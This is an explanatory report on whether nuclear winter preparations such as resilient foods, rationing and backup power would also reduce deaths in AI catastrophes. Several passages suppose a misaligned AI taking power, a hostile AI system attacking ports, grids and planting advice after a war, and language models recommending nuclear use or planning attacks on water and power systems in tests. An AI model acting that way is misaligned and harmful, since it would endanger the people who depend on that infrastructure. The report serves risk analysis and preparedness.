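# Does Preparing for Nuclear Winter Also Protect Against AI Catastrophes?

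## Nuclear winter preparations and the kinds of AI catastrophe

Nuclear winter is the years of cold and dim sunlight that would follow a nuclear war if soot from burning cities blocked the sun. Since 2014, when David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce published the book *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, a small research field has studied how people could feed themselves through such years. Related plans cover how to keep some power running and pass messages. Several of the catastrophes that people now fear from artificial intelligence would also leave very large numbers of people short of food, electricity or reliable information, so the same plans might save lives there too. A preparation for nuclear winter *carries over* to an AI catastrophe if it would also reduce deaths in that catastrophe.

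The answer depends on the scenario because AI catastrophes would not all damage the same things. A nuclear winter would block sunlight but leave factories standing, at least in unbombed countries. A successful cyberattack on the world's power grids would do roughly the reverse, leaving crops with sunlight but shutting down pumps, mills and fertiliser plants. A factory that makes protein from natural gas could therefore be invaluable in a nuclear winter but useless after such a cyberattack, while stored grain would feed people in either case.

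### From burning cities to failed harvests

The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion over a city ignites flammable material for kilometres around, and the blast wave then breaks buildings and gas lines, starting more fires. Where there is enough fuel, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a stationary fire that pulls in air from all sides and sends its smoke up in a single strong column. The fullest recent review of what happens next is the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested.

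The effect of smoke on the climate depends heavily on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain and settling remove most particles in about a week. The stratosphere, which begins somewhere between 7 and 20 km up depending on latitude, is too dry for rain, and particles there last for years and spread around the globe. Black soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which lifts it further. The National Academies note that satellites recorded smoke from the Australian wildfires rising from 14 to 30 km between January and March 2020. Under such a layer the land cools quickly, rainfall patterns shift within about two weeks, and growing seasons shorten or disappear.

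Researchers measure the severity of nuclear winters in teragrams (Tg) of soot, where one teragram is one million tonnes. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025), the field's main review, draws on six simulated wars that put between 5 and 150 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. In the 5 Tg case, India and Pakistan fight a war with 100 weapons, each about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Calories from the main staple crops fall by 7% over the following five years, a bigger drop than any since global records began in 1961. At 47 Tg, the drop reaches 50%. In the 150 Tg case, a war with 4,400 weapons strikes the United States, Russia, China and several American allies, and calories fall by around 90% in the worst years.

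### How much soot would rise

Scientists disagree sharply about whether a war would put that much soot into the stratosphere. The National Academies set out the soot that a fire produces as a product of four terms:

soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned

Because the four terms are multiplied, an error of a factor of two in each can produce an error of a factor of sixteen in the result. None of the four is well known for a modern city. For the last term, Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist whose group has produced many of the high estimates, assumed with his colleagues that each kilogram of fuel produces 20 grams of soot. Measurements from burning structures average under 8 grams, and forest fires produce about half a gram.

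The area term has a similar problem. Many climate studies assume that every detonation starts a mass fire, which the review's committee considered unlikely. A rule of thumb from the Second World War is that a firestorm needs at least 40 kg of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at once and little wind. One inventory of American cities found averages of 14 to 21 kg per square metre, though commercial and industrial districts hold much more. But smoke may reach the stratosphere without a firestorm. The Australian fires were not firestorms in this sense, yet the National Academies estimate that about 28% of their smoke particles reached the stratosphere, with an uncertainty of plus or minus 27 percentage points.

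The best-known low estimate comes from *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), in which Reisner and colleagues simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and concluded that widespread global cooling was unlikely. They deliberately overestimated the soot by assuming that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot. Their worst case produced 3.69 Tg, not far below the 5 Tg from the smallest war in the high estimates. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of the soot reaches the stratosphere.

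The National Academies committee did not settle the matter. It ran no models of its own and did not connect particular wars to particular outcomes. The largest scenario it suggested for future modelling has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number behind the 150 Tg case. Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers broadly agree that a large mass of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagree about whether it would get there. He adds that universities and civilian agencies are on one side of this disagreement and the US nuclear weapons laboratories are on the other, and he is openly critical of the laboratories. The institutions' motives, however, are not evidence of how much soot a burning apartment block gives off.

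A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. No US federal agency has set up a research programme on the question, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the abstract of an October lecture by Toon at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. If the low estimates are right, food plans that help only when sunlight is blocked lose much of their value, while plans that would also help in other disasters lose less.

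### What the preparations are

They fall into four groups: food production, food stocks and rationing, backup power, and communications.

Most of the research has been on food production, especially resilient foods, which people could still produce at scale if ordinary farming failed. García Martínez and colleagues count a method as resilient if it can feed a significant part of the world's population, keep producing while resources are scarce, and expand fast enough to be ready before stored food runs out. Their list includes moving cold-tolerant crops such as potatoes and rapeseed towards the tropics, building simple plastic greenhouses, farming seaweed, clearing new cropland, and growing edible microbes in tanks. Greenhouses might supply about 30% of the world's food needs after the first year if manufacturers could make enough plastic sheet, but nobody has tried to build them nearly that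 fast.

Stocks and rationing have to cover the gap until then. The world holds enough food for around six months. The quickest way to stretch it is to stop feeding crops to animals, which now eat 36% of the world's crop calories; another 9% goes to biofuels and other uses. Chickens need about 8 calories of feed for each calorie of food they yield, and cattle need more than 30. If people ate all the crops directly, available calories would rise by about 70%, enough for some 4 billion more people. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that redirecting crops to people, together with rationing, careful use of stocks and less waste, would raise supply in a severe nuclear winter from 15% to 51% of what the world needs. These measures require no new technology, but they would still leave about half the need unmet.

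The food plans also depend on international trade, which requires ships, ports and governments willing to export. If that trade stopped in a severe nuclear winter, famine would affect between 32% and 85% of the population even if various resilient foods were being produced.

Backup power means generators, solar panels with batteries, and small local grids that can run water pumps, clinics and grain mills when the main grid is down. It belongs among nuclear winter preparations because a nuclear war would damage infrastructure as well as crops. Even a limited exchange could bring down water and power systems far from any explosion, according to *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation.

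The other three preparations depend on emergency communications, such as radio links that work without the internet. Moving crops, for example, would require farmers in the tropics to learn within one season to grow plants that are new to many of them, using seed from elsewhere. Someone would have to tell them what to sow and when, and they would have to believe the advice.

### Foods that need industry and foods that do not

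García Martínez and colleagues organise their review around two kinds of disaster. *Sunlight loss*, which they call an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario, is a sudden fall in sunlight large enough to ruin harvests. It could be caused by nuclear winter, a giant volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact. *Infrastructure loss* is a long, widespread failure of electricity and industry, called global catastrophic infrastructure loss when it is worldwide. It could be caused by a solar storm, the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear weapon exploded at high altitude, coordinated cyberattacks, or a pandemic so severe that too few people are at work to run essential services. The researchers also identify rapid progress in AI as a possible risk factor for infrastructure loss and, separately, for nuclear war. A full-scale nuclear war could cause both losses at once.

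Losing sunlight and losing infrastructure call for different foods. Jehn (2024) explains in *Resilient foods* that after sunlight loss the food system is short of energy, because the sun normally supplies a vast amount of it free. After infrastructure loss the sunlight still arrives, but farms lack fertiliser, pesticide and perhaps fuel for the tractors. Single-cell protein, made from edible microbes grown in tanks, suits the first disaster but not the second. The microbes can live on natural gas or hydrogen and need no daylight, but the tanks need heat, ammonia and a working grid. Seaweed suits both, since it tolerates dim light and people have farmed it with simple equipment for centuries.

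Greenhouses are harder to classify. Jehn puts them among the foods for infrastructure loss because they need little besides sun. García Martínez and colleagues discuss them chiefly as a way to keep crops warm in a nuclear winter, and worry about the supply of plastic sheet, which comes from factories. Both views are reasonable, since much depends on which version of a food one has in mind. Crop relocation also depends on industry in the models, whose high yields assume heavy use of fertiliser and seed shipped across borders. Grass-fed cattle seem to need no industry, but most dairy herds in rich countries are Holsteins bred to eat grain, and nobody is sure how they would fare for years on straw. García Martínez and colleagues describe the placements in their chart of foods as approximate, and the chart leaves out cost and speed.

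Most AI catastrophes would leave the sky clear, so whether a food needs working industry will often matter more than whether it needs sunlight.

### Where preparation sits among the defences

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides protection against catastrophe into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops one that has started from growing to a global scale. Resilience lets people survive and recover from a global catastrophe. The paper treats the probability of extinction as the chance that a disaster starts, times the chance that it then becomes global, times the chance that a global disaster kills everyone. Halving any one of these chances therefore halves the probability of extinction.

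Nuclear winter preparations belong almost entirely to the third layer. A seaweed farm, for example, doesn't make a war or a dangerous AI system less likely. Such preparations can help only after the other two layers have failed, and only if the catastrophe leaves survivors whom food, power or information can still save. The same arithmetic applies to deaths short of extinction, and most of the case for storing food and planning rations rests on preventing those deaths.

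### The AI catastrophes and three questions about each

The catastrophes differ a good deal in what they would destroy:

- An AI system could help to start a nuclear war, for instance through a false warning or by speeding up a crisis.
- Attackers using AI, or AI systems acting on their own, could shut down power grids and waterworks, perhaps for long enough to amount to infrastructure loss.
- Communications could fail, either because networks go down or because they carry so many convincing forgeries that nobody can trust an official message.
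- AI could wreck the economy while harvests continue, so that food exists and people cannot pay for it.
- Someone could use AI to engineer a disease that attacks people or staple crops.
- A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, could take power over humanity that people cannot win back.
- Governments could deliberately cut off electricity, data centres or networks to stop an AI system, and so cause the infrastructure loss themselves.

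Whether a preparation for nuclear winter would also help in any of these AI catastrophes depends partly on what the catastrophe disrupts. It may disrupt sunlight, electricity, trade, wages, trust or the health of the workforce, and often several of them in sequence.

A preparation can fail if it depends on whatever the catastrophe has broken, and this dependence is easy to miss. A backup generator, for example, needs diesel, and the pumps at the diesel depot run on electricity. Several backups that look separate may also share one supplier or one piece of software and fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If they share an AI system, an AI catastrophe may disable them just when they are needed.

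An AI catastrophe may involve an opponent that can adapt to preparations, which soot cannot do. A hostile state, a criminal group or an AI system with goals of its own might target a seaweed farm, or the radio station that tells people where the food is.

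## Nuclear war triggered by AI

If AI helped to start a nuclear war, burning cities would send up the same soot as in any other nuclear war and harvests would fail for the same reasons, so the plans for feeding people through a nuclear winter would apply in full. A harder problem is that a war between major powers would also wreck factories, ports and perhaps governments, which several of the plans rely on. An AI system that contributed to the war might also go on doing harm afterward.

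### How AI could contribute to a nuclear war

The oldest worry is that a false alarm could start a nuclear war. In 1983, an early-warning system reported to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, that the United States had launched five missiles. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, the alert came at the system's highest confidence level, and protocol required Petrov to report it to his superiors immediately. Instead, he told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. He was right, as the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missiles. AI could make such errors rarer by comparing data from more sensors, but it can also give wrong answers with high confidence, and a faster system leaves less time for someone like Petrov to question an alert. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded in 2025 that AI in nuclear and related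 weapon systems improves warning and speeds up decisions, but also raises the risk of unintended escalation. There is already little time to spare. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert in January 2026, nearly all Russian or American, according to SIPRI figures in Brussels Signal (2026).

Leaders might also get bad advice from AI. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the country the model advised and asking every question five times. In about half the scenarios, the model had to choose how far to escalate a crisis. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these were threats. Google's Gemini chose nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers. The models' inconsistency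 is more troubling, since all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. An official who asked again could easily get a different recommendation.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London saw much more nuclear use in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), where three models played against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for a battlefield, in between 64% and 86% of their games. None ever chose any of the eight available concessions. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation imitated accidents by replacing an already extreme move with a worse one. Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the effect of deadlines is hard to isolate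 because they came with particular scenarios.

Much of the difference between the two results probably comes from the set-up. Payne had models compete over many turns, while Jensen and colleagues asked models for one recommendation at a time. Neither experiment included the human officials who would receive such advice, and stronger models have come out since.

Attacks on command systems could also lead to nuclear war. A government that loses contact with its missile forces may not know whether the cause is a hacker, a fault or the start of a nuclear attack. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, warns that cyber, space and information operations have created new paths to nuclear use that have not been thoroughly explored in national policies. AI could make such operations easier, and could also produce forged orders or false reports of attacks during a crisis.

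Finally, a state might fear losing an AI race. SIPRI notes that a nuclear-armed state that believes its conventional forces are inferior may be more inclined to use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. If AI gave one side's conventional forces a large advantage, the other side could be in that position. This is an argument about incentives, and there is no good estimate of how much it adds to the risk.

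Promises of human control address only part of the risk that AI triggers a nuclear war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that no major military operation should begin without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The same week, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

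A person who must approve a launch still depends on warnings and options that AI may have produced. Better communication between the US and China might help more with a false alarm. In September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

### Why the cause makes little difference to the food plans

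Scientists disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put into the stratosphere, but the amount does not depend on whether a general, a faulty satellite or a language model triggered the war.

The number of deaths a preparation can be expected to prevent is the probability of nuclear war multiplied by the number of deaths it would prevent if war came. AI mainly affects the probability. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raised the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1.0% to 1.2%. Every food plan for nuclear winter would then be expected to prevent a fifth more deaths, without any change to the plan.

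Direct deaths from a nuclear war could reach tens to hundreds of millions. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that between 260 million and 5.3 billion people could lack enough food two years after a war, depending on how much soot the war produced and how food systems responded. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) restates that range.

The route to war affects how much notice people would get. A war over AI supremacy might follow months of tension, in which governments could buy grain and move seed, but a war that began with a false alarm might give no notice. Seed stores, trained farmers and agreements between neighbouring countries would be ready in either case if they were set up in advance, whereas governments that waited for a serious crisis before preparing might never get the chance.

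### Crops and seaweed under the soot

*Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* (Blouin, Rivers and colleagues, 2025) simulates maize, wheat, soybeans, rice, potatoes and rapeseed under three amounts of soot. If farmers kept to today's planting patterns, calories from these crops would fall in the worst year by 23% with 16 Tg of soot, 53% with 47 Tg and 85% with 150 Tg. In the mildest case, growing more rice and maize would help because they yield many calories wherever it is still warm enough. In the severe cases, farmers would have to convert large areas to cold-tolerant crops such as rapeseed. At 150 Tg, this could raise production from 15% of normal to about 30%, which might save billions of lives but would not prevent widespread famine.

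Most of the research on these food plans comes from people associated with one charity, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which Denkenberger co-founded in 2017, so results from elsewhere are useful. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi et al., 2025) used a different crop model and looked only at maize. It found that maize production could fall by 7% after a small regional war and by 80% after a 150 Tg war. The 80% figure is close to ALLFED's figure for all six crops.

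Nobody had checked any of these models against plants growing in such dim, cold conditions. Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) made a start in *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* by growing wheat, rapeseed and potatoes in chambers that reproduced the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter. Under tropical conditions, all three crops produced usable yields, and wheat reached about 60% of today's global average. Under temperate conditions, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The researchers could still gather the grain by hand, but a combine harvester would recover much less from a flattened field. The crop models do not include this kind of failure, so they may be too optimistic about temperate cereals. Rapeseed stayed upright, which supports the case for moving towards it. The yields themselves deserve little weight because the experiment was tiny, with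 three pots of wheat for each watering treatment in the tropical chamber and single pots of the other crops.

Seaweed would suffer much less than land crops because it would still grow well across large parts of the tropics. *Seaweed cultivation* (Hinge, Grilo and colleagues, 2025) maps shallow coastal waters within 46 km of a port and combines the map with projected growth after a 150 Tg war. For each patch of sea, it selects the cheapest way to grow and dry the seaweed, either by hand in the Indonesian style or with machinery. It estimates that the world could produce about 250 million dry tonnes a year for $500 a tonne or less. Seaweed could supply around 10% of people's calorie needs, but its fibre and iodine would make it hard to eat much more without extra processing.

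Reaching that 10% would take over 15 million hectares of seaweed farms, more than 90 times the area of seaweed farms in 2015. Growing the seaweed takes little more than ropes, poles and boats, but drying it is harder. Fresh seaweed is almost nine-tenths water, and in a nuclear winter the air in most of the best growing areas would be too humid to dry it. Drying that much seaweed would take about 350 million tonnes of coal a year. This is only around 4% of what the world mined in 2023, but the coal would have to reach tropical coasts after a nuclear war. If wood were the only fuel, drying would cost $350 to $550 a tonne instead of $200 to $250.

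### Frozen pipes and lost factories

Nuclear winter would damage water systems as well as farms. Water pipes are buried just deep enough to escape the usual frost, but in a much colder climate the frost would reach them. In *Frost depth increase under a nuclear winter scenario*, Lamilla Cuellar, Palm and colleagues (2025) used climate data from a simulated war between Russia and the United States to estimate the new frost depth, then compared it with estimates of where cities have pipes. Few countries publish maps of their pipes, so the researchers inferred the networks from satellite images of lights and built-up land, and from data on population and street length. They concluded that 5 to 9 million km of pipe in 92 countries could freeze, cutting off the main water supply of more than 2 billion people.

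A simple countermeasure is to pile soil on top of the pipes. Williams, Feng and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Protection of subterranean water infrastructure in an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario* that this would take 113 to 141 days in several of their scenarios and reduce the number of people affected to about 161 million. Electric heating cables would help very little, since manufacturers could supply enough for less than 1% of the vulnerable pipes. Four or five months is not long for a job of this size, and a city that first heard of the problem after the war would probably lose much of that time.

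The war would also destroy factories that make fertiliser, pesticide, machinery and fuel. *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger, 2024) estimates the loss by calculating how far each explosion would destroy buildings and laying those circles over a map of industrial sites. It then accounts for surviving factories that would stop because they had lost their suppliers, using a curve fitted to seven historical disruptions that relates the share of infrastructure lost to the fall in output.

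In the larger scenario, Russia hits the United States with 2,030 warheads and suffers proportionally similar damage. Industrial output falls by about 58% in each country and by at least 20% worldwide. Seven past disruptions are a weak basis for predicting the effects of a nuclear war, especially since none of them can have resembled one. The estimates also leave out financial panic, electromagnetic pulse and the spread of the war to other NATO countries, all of which would increase the loss.

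### A worked example at 30 Tg

Much of the research focuses on the 150 Tg case because it is the worst that anyone has modelled in detail. ALLFED's own middle estimate for a full-scale war between NATO and Russia is much lower, at about 30 Tg of soot, with 35% of crop yields lost to the change in climate (JuanGarcia, 2025, *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience*). In this scenario, the war also disrupts between a third and a half of global industry, which cuts yields by about 20% through shortages of inputs such as fertiliser, and trade breaks down widely. The source is a funding appeal that doesn't show how the figures were derived, but the 35% loss is similar to the 37% found by linear interpolation between the crop relocation results for 16 Tg and 47 Tg.

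If the two losses multiply, the harvest is

0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52

or 52% of normal. Multiplying assumes that missing fertiliser takes a fifth of whatever the cold has left. The truth could be better, because a crop that is short of warmth may gain little from fertiliser anyway. It could also be worse, if plants under stress need the missing inputs more.

People could recover much of this loss by eating the crops that now go to animals and fuel. Cassidy, West and colleagues' *Redefining agricultural yields* (2013) estimates that eating all of them would raise the available calories by about 70%, after accounting for the lost meat, milk and eggs. The same increase on the smaller harvest would give people 88% of the food they now get from crops (0.52 × 1.70 = 0.88). Redirecting only half of the feed and fuel crops would give them about 70%. The table repeats the calculation for other combinations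 of losses.

| How the climate and input losses combine | No crops redirected | Half of feed and fuel crops redirected | All redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add up (35% + 20%) | 45% | 61% | 77% |
| They multiply | 52% | 70% | 88% |
| They overlap fully (only the 35% counts) | 65% | 88% | 111% |

*Food available from crops, as a share of today's.*

Redirection therefore makes a bigger difference than the uncertainty about how the losses combine. In the middle row, it closes three-quarters of the shortfall without any new seaweed farms or greenhouses. Reducing waste could close part of the remaining gap, since Hinge and colleagues add 30% to what people need to eat to allow for waste in shops and distribution. Crop relocation and seaweed would also add food, but they would take longer. A farmer can stop feeding maize to cattle almost at once, provided the maize can be taken to a mill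 and then to people.

But these are world averages, and the spare feed is in countries that raise a lot of livestock on grain. The United States, one of the largest, would be a main target. A poor country that imports its wheat and feeds little grain to animals would gain almost nothing from redirection unless another country exported food to it. With trade breaking down, a world total of 88% could easily include some countries with plenty of food and others that are starving.

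### When sunlight and industry fail together

JuanGarcia thinks a full-scale war would very likely include electromagnetic pulse attacks over the United States and the European Union, even if the rest of the world escapes them. These attacks could knock out power grids, and the affected regions would then lose sunlight and industry at the same time. Factory-made foods such as single-cell protein would mostly fail there, as would industrial seaweed drying. In November 2025, ALLFED was still looking for about $80,000 to continue its research on this combined loss.

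The most useful study so far, *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry* (Monteiro, Hinge et al., 2025), assumes that industry has collapsed everywhere. It estimates how much winter wheat people could grow after a 150 Tg war with draft animals and no fertiliser. It allocates each country's working animals to its fields and finds enough to cultivate over 700 million hectares of existing cropland and 120 million hectares of new land, mostly in the tropics. This would produce 8.3 billion tonnes of wheat over seven years, and production would eventually meet 80% of humanity's calorie needs.

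However, only 30% of the need would be met. The animals would eat a quarter of the wheat, bringing the 80% down to roughly 60%. Most of the remaining loss would come from the collapse of trade, because some countries would grow more wheat than their people could eat and be unable to export the surplus. A few working ships might therefore feed as many people as a great deal of extra ploughing, even if farmers had only oxen and hand tools.

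The growth chamber result suggests that temperate wheat may fall over in the dim light, which would be disastrous for machine harvesting but less so for people already cutting it by hand. But hand-harvesting takes many workers, who would also need food. Draft animals would be scarce too, because rich countries replaced most of theirs with tractors long ago and cannot breed new ones in a season.

### Hoarding, ruined governments and an AI that is still active

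Export bans could undo much of this within weeks. During the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, governments restricted exports to protect their own people, and prices rose further for everyone else. A nuclear winter would give them much stronger reasons to do so. Bans would particularly threaten the seaweed plan, since Indonesia, Nigeria and India together account for over a third of the potential output at $1,000 a tonne or less. Many of the suitable countries would also need to import drying equipment. Hinge and colleagues expect local surpluses to create a strong incentive to export. Farmers may have that incentive, but a frightened government could still close the ports. Households and traders would hoard for similar reasons, though a rationing plan they already knew and trusted might calm them.

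Rationing and redirection also require a working government, which would have to decide to use feed grain as food for people, pay or compel its owners to give it up, and organise trucks. In the countries that fought the war, the ministries with those powers might be gone. Plans that regional officials hold on paper would still be usable, and so would plans in countries far from the fighting. This is a reason to do more of the planning outside the likely targets. ALLFED has proposed projects of this sort in Australia and Southeast Asia, where a working government could also help its neighbours.

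The remaining danger is specific to AI. A system that broke into command networks in pursuit of its own goal, or on behalf of a government that is still fighting, might go on to attack power stations, ports or the planting instructions sent to farmers. If the system merely misread a sensor or gave a president poor advice, its part in the catastrophe ends once the missiles have been launched, and the survivors face an ordinary nuclear winter. The war could also disable a hostile system, because AI needs electricity, data centres and spare parts, and a country that has lost 58% of its industrial output will struggle to supply them. However, data centres in countries outside the war might keep running.

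Against a hostile AI system, the simplest preparations are the safest. An attacker working through a network cannot easily stop thousands of villages from tying seaweed to ropes, or remove the soil covering a water main. A central database of grain stocks, or a single automated system that assigns ships to ports, would be much easier to attack. The food plans would still apply to such a war, but planners would need to make sure the plans can work without networks the AI system can reach.

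## AI-enabled attacks on power and water systems

Hackers could cut millions of people off from electricity and clean water without a war. An outage that covered much of the world for months would count as infrastructure loss. In 2026 hackers interfered with water systems in several US states, and US agencies warned that AI was making such attacks easier, but the known disruption has been limited. The value of nuclear winter preparations depends mostly on how long an outage could last, because people can get through a two-day blackout with torches and bottled water but would need other ways to pump water and heat homes during a two-month one.

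### The attacks of 2026

Utilities run many of their pumps, valves and switches with small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers. Some utilities connect these controllers to the internet so that staff or contractors can adjust them remotely, which also gives hackers a way in. Hackers linked to Iran have disrupted controllers in the United States since at least March 2026, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint warning from the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury. In a few cases this interrupted operations and cost the victims money. At one site the hackers changed a controller's program so that it overrode the instructions keeping the equipment within safe limits. They also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so machinery could reach a dangerous state without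 stopping or alerting its operators.

A broader attack on water systems followed in late July. State officials said it targeted more than 30 systems in Minnesota, McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. By 4 August the number of affected states had reached 12, according to *Water Systems In Five More States Hit By Cyberattacks* (2026), a brief news item from the radio station KPRC AM 950. Some utilities took their control systems offline and ran the plants by hand, Lyngaas (2026) writes in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*. US officials suspected Iranian groups of the Minnesota attack, according to ABC13 Houston's *Feds issue warning to local water systems over increased cyberattacks* (2026). It is not clear whether the hackers used AI.

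Around the same time, the Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant and caused a four-day shutdown. The type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown in late August, according to *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026). The British energy department said the incident affected a small-scale generator and never put the wider energy system at risk (Israel Hayom, 2026).

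The clearest official evidence about AI comes from *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (19 August 2026). In it, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, DOE and EPA warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against a common family of industrial controllers. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The agencies judged that the hackers were studying their targets and testing tools to prepare for later disruption.

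AI reduces the time and expertise hackers need to attack power and water systems, but it has not given them a fundamentally new way in, according to the experts Sabin interviewed. An attacker might once have had to obtain a controller or study its manuals, whereas AI can now do much of that work. This could greatly increase the number of attacks, because the obscurity of their equipment used to protect many small utilities that had little other security.

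On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure organisations around the world since at least October. According to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), the concern was that AI makes it easier to breach computer systems and steal data, which is far less than causing a blackout. CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. People still choose the targets and supervise the tools, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), and the FBI gave no count of incidents.

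None of these incidents caused a long or widespread loss of power or water. In some towns the hackers altered the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Large blackouts still tend to have more ordinary causes. The IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, attributes Chile's worst blackout in 15 years, in February 2025, to a failure in the equipment that protects a transmission line.

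People are nevertheless quick to suspect hackers. After parts of Israel lost power on 26 November 2026, the Times of India reported a cyberattack and asked whether Iran was responsible, but Industrial Cyber Brief's *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (2026) cautioned that nobody had confirmed the cause. According to Cedar News' *Power Restored in Israel After Short Circuit Triggers 20-Minute Outages* (2026), the outage lasted about 20 minutes and the Israel Electric Corporation blamed a short circuit. No official has since attributed the outage to an attack.

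### How well AI models plan attacks

A test published in October 2026 suggests that some AI models could help with much more serious attacks. Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. The researchers gave the models information about potential targets and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach a particular objective (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). In 2,520 of the nearly 17,000 tests, the model tried to construct a complete plan.

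Three of the ten models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Three models that the researchers considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%.

Frenos sells security, so it benefits if utilities find the results alarming. It also did not name the models, which makes the results hard to check. A plan that looks complete on paper may fail at a real waterworks, where the drawings are out of date and an operator may notice a pump behaving oddly. However, the researchers used a fairly simple setup, and Frenos's chief technology officer thinks better tools would have raised the scores. The 36.2% may be the most worrying figure, because no company can monitor or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

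### Why an outage might last for months

Law professor William Banks told Skinner (2026), in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, that if attackers breached part of the US grid, customers would probably lose power for "days or weeks". An outage would probably last months only if the attack damaged equipment that is hard to replace, the grid was very difficult to restart, or the attackers kept attacking.

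Large transformers, which change the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and cities, are the hardest equipment to replace. The biggest weigh hundreds of tonnes and are often built to order, so a replacement can take more than a year to arrive. A grid can usually work around the loss of one or two. Losing dozens at once would leave some regions without a full supply until new ones arrived, and factories without power would have trouble building them. None of the known attacks of 2026 caused damage close to this scale, but the hackers who disabled alarms and safety limits interfered with protections that keep industrial machinery from destroying itself.

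Restarting a dead grid is difficult even if nothing has broken. Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. Operators therefore begin with a few stations that can start alone, often hydroelectric plants or plants with diesel generators. They use these to power a line to the next station, and then connect customers in small blocks. Supply has to match demand throughout, or equipment disconnects automatically to prevent damage and the operators have to begin again. They also have limited time because the batteries that keep substation controls and telephones working may run down within hours. Spain and Portugal restored most of their power within about a day of their 2025 blackout, but neighbours whose grids still worked helped them, and a country would not have that help if infrastructure failed worldwide.

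Attackers can also prevent repairs. In August 2026, masked gunmen shot a transformer in southern Israel, and repair crews fled when men with rifles approached them, resulting in a daylong blackout (Curiel, 2026, *Southern Israelis endure daylong blackout after masked gunmen shoot transformer, threaten crews*). A hacker who still had access to a utility's network could obstruct repairs from another continent, perhaps many times.

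A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a grid needs *d* uninterrupted days to restart, that attacks succeed at random moments, at an average rate of *a* per day, and that each success sends the operators back to the beginning. The expected time to finish is then

days = (e^(a × d) − 1) / a

where e is about 2.718. The table uses this formula for a grid that needs three days. It also shows what happens if operators restart the same grid as six separate islands, one after another. Each island takes half a day, and an attack on one does not affect those already running.

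| Successful attacks | Whole grid at once | Six separate islands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 days | 3 days |
| One a week | 3.7 days | 3.1 days |
| One a day | 19 days | 3.9 days |
| Two a day | 201 days | 5.2 days |

*Expected time to restore power, for illustration.*

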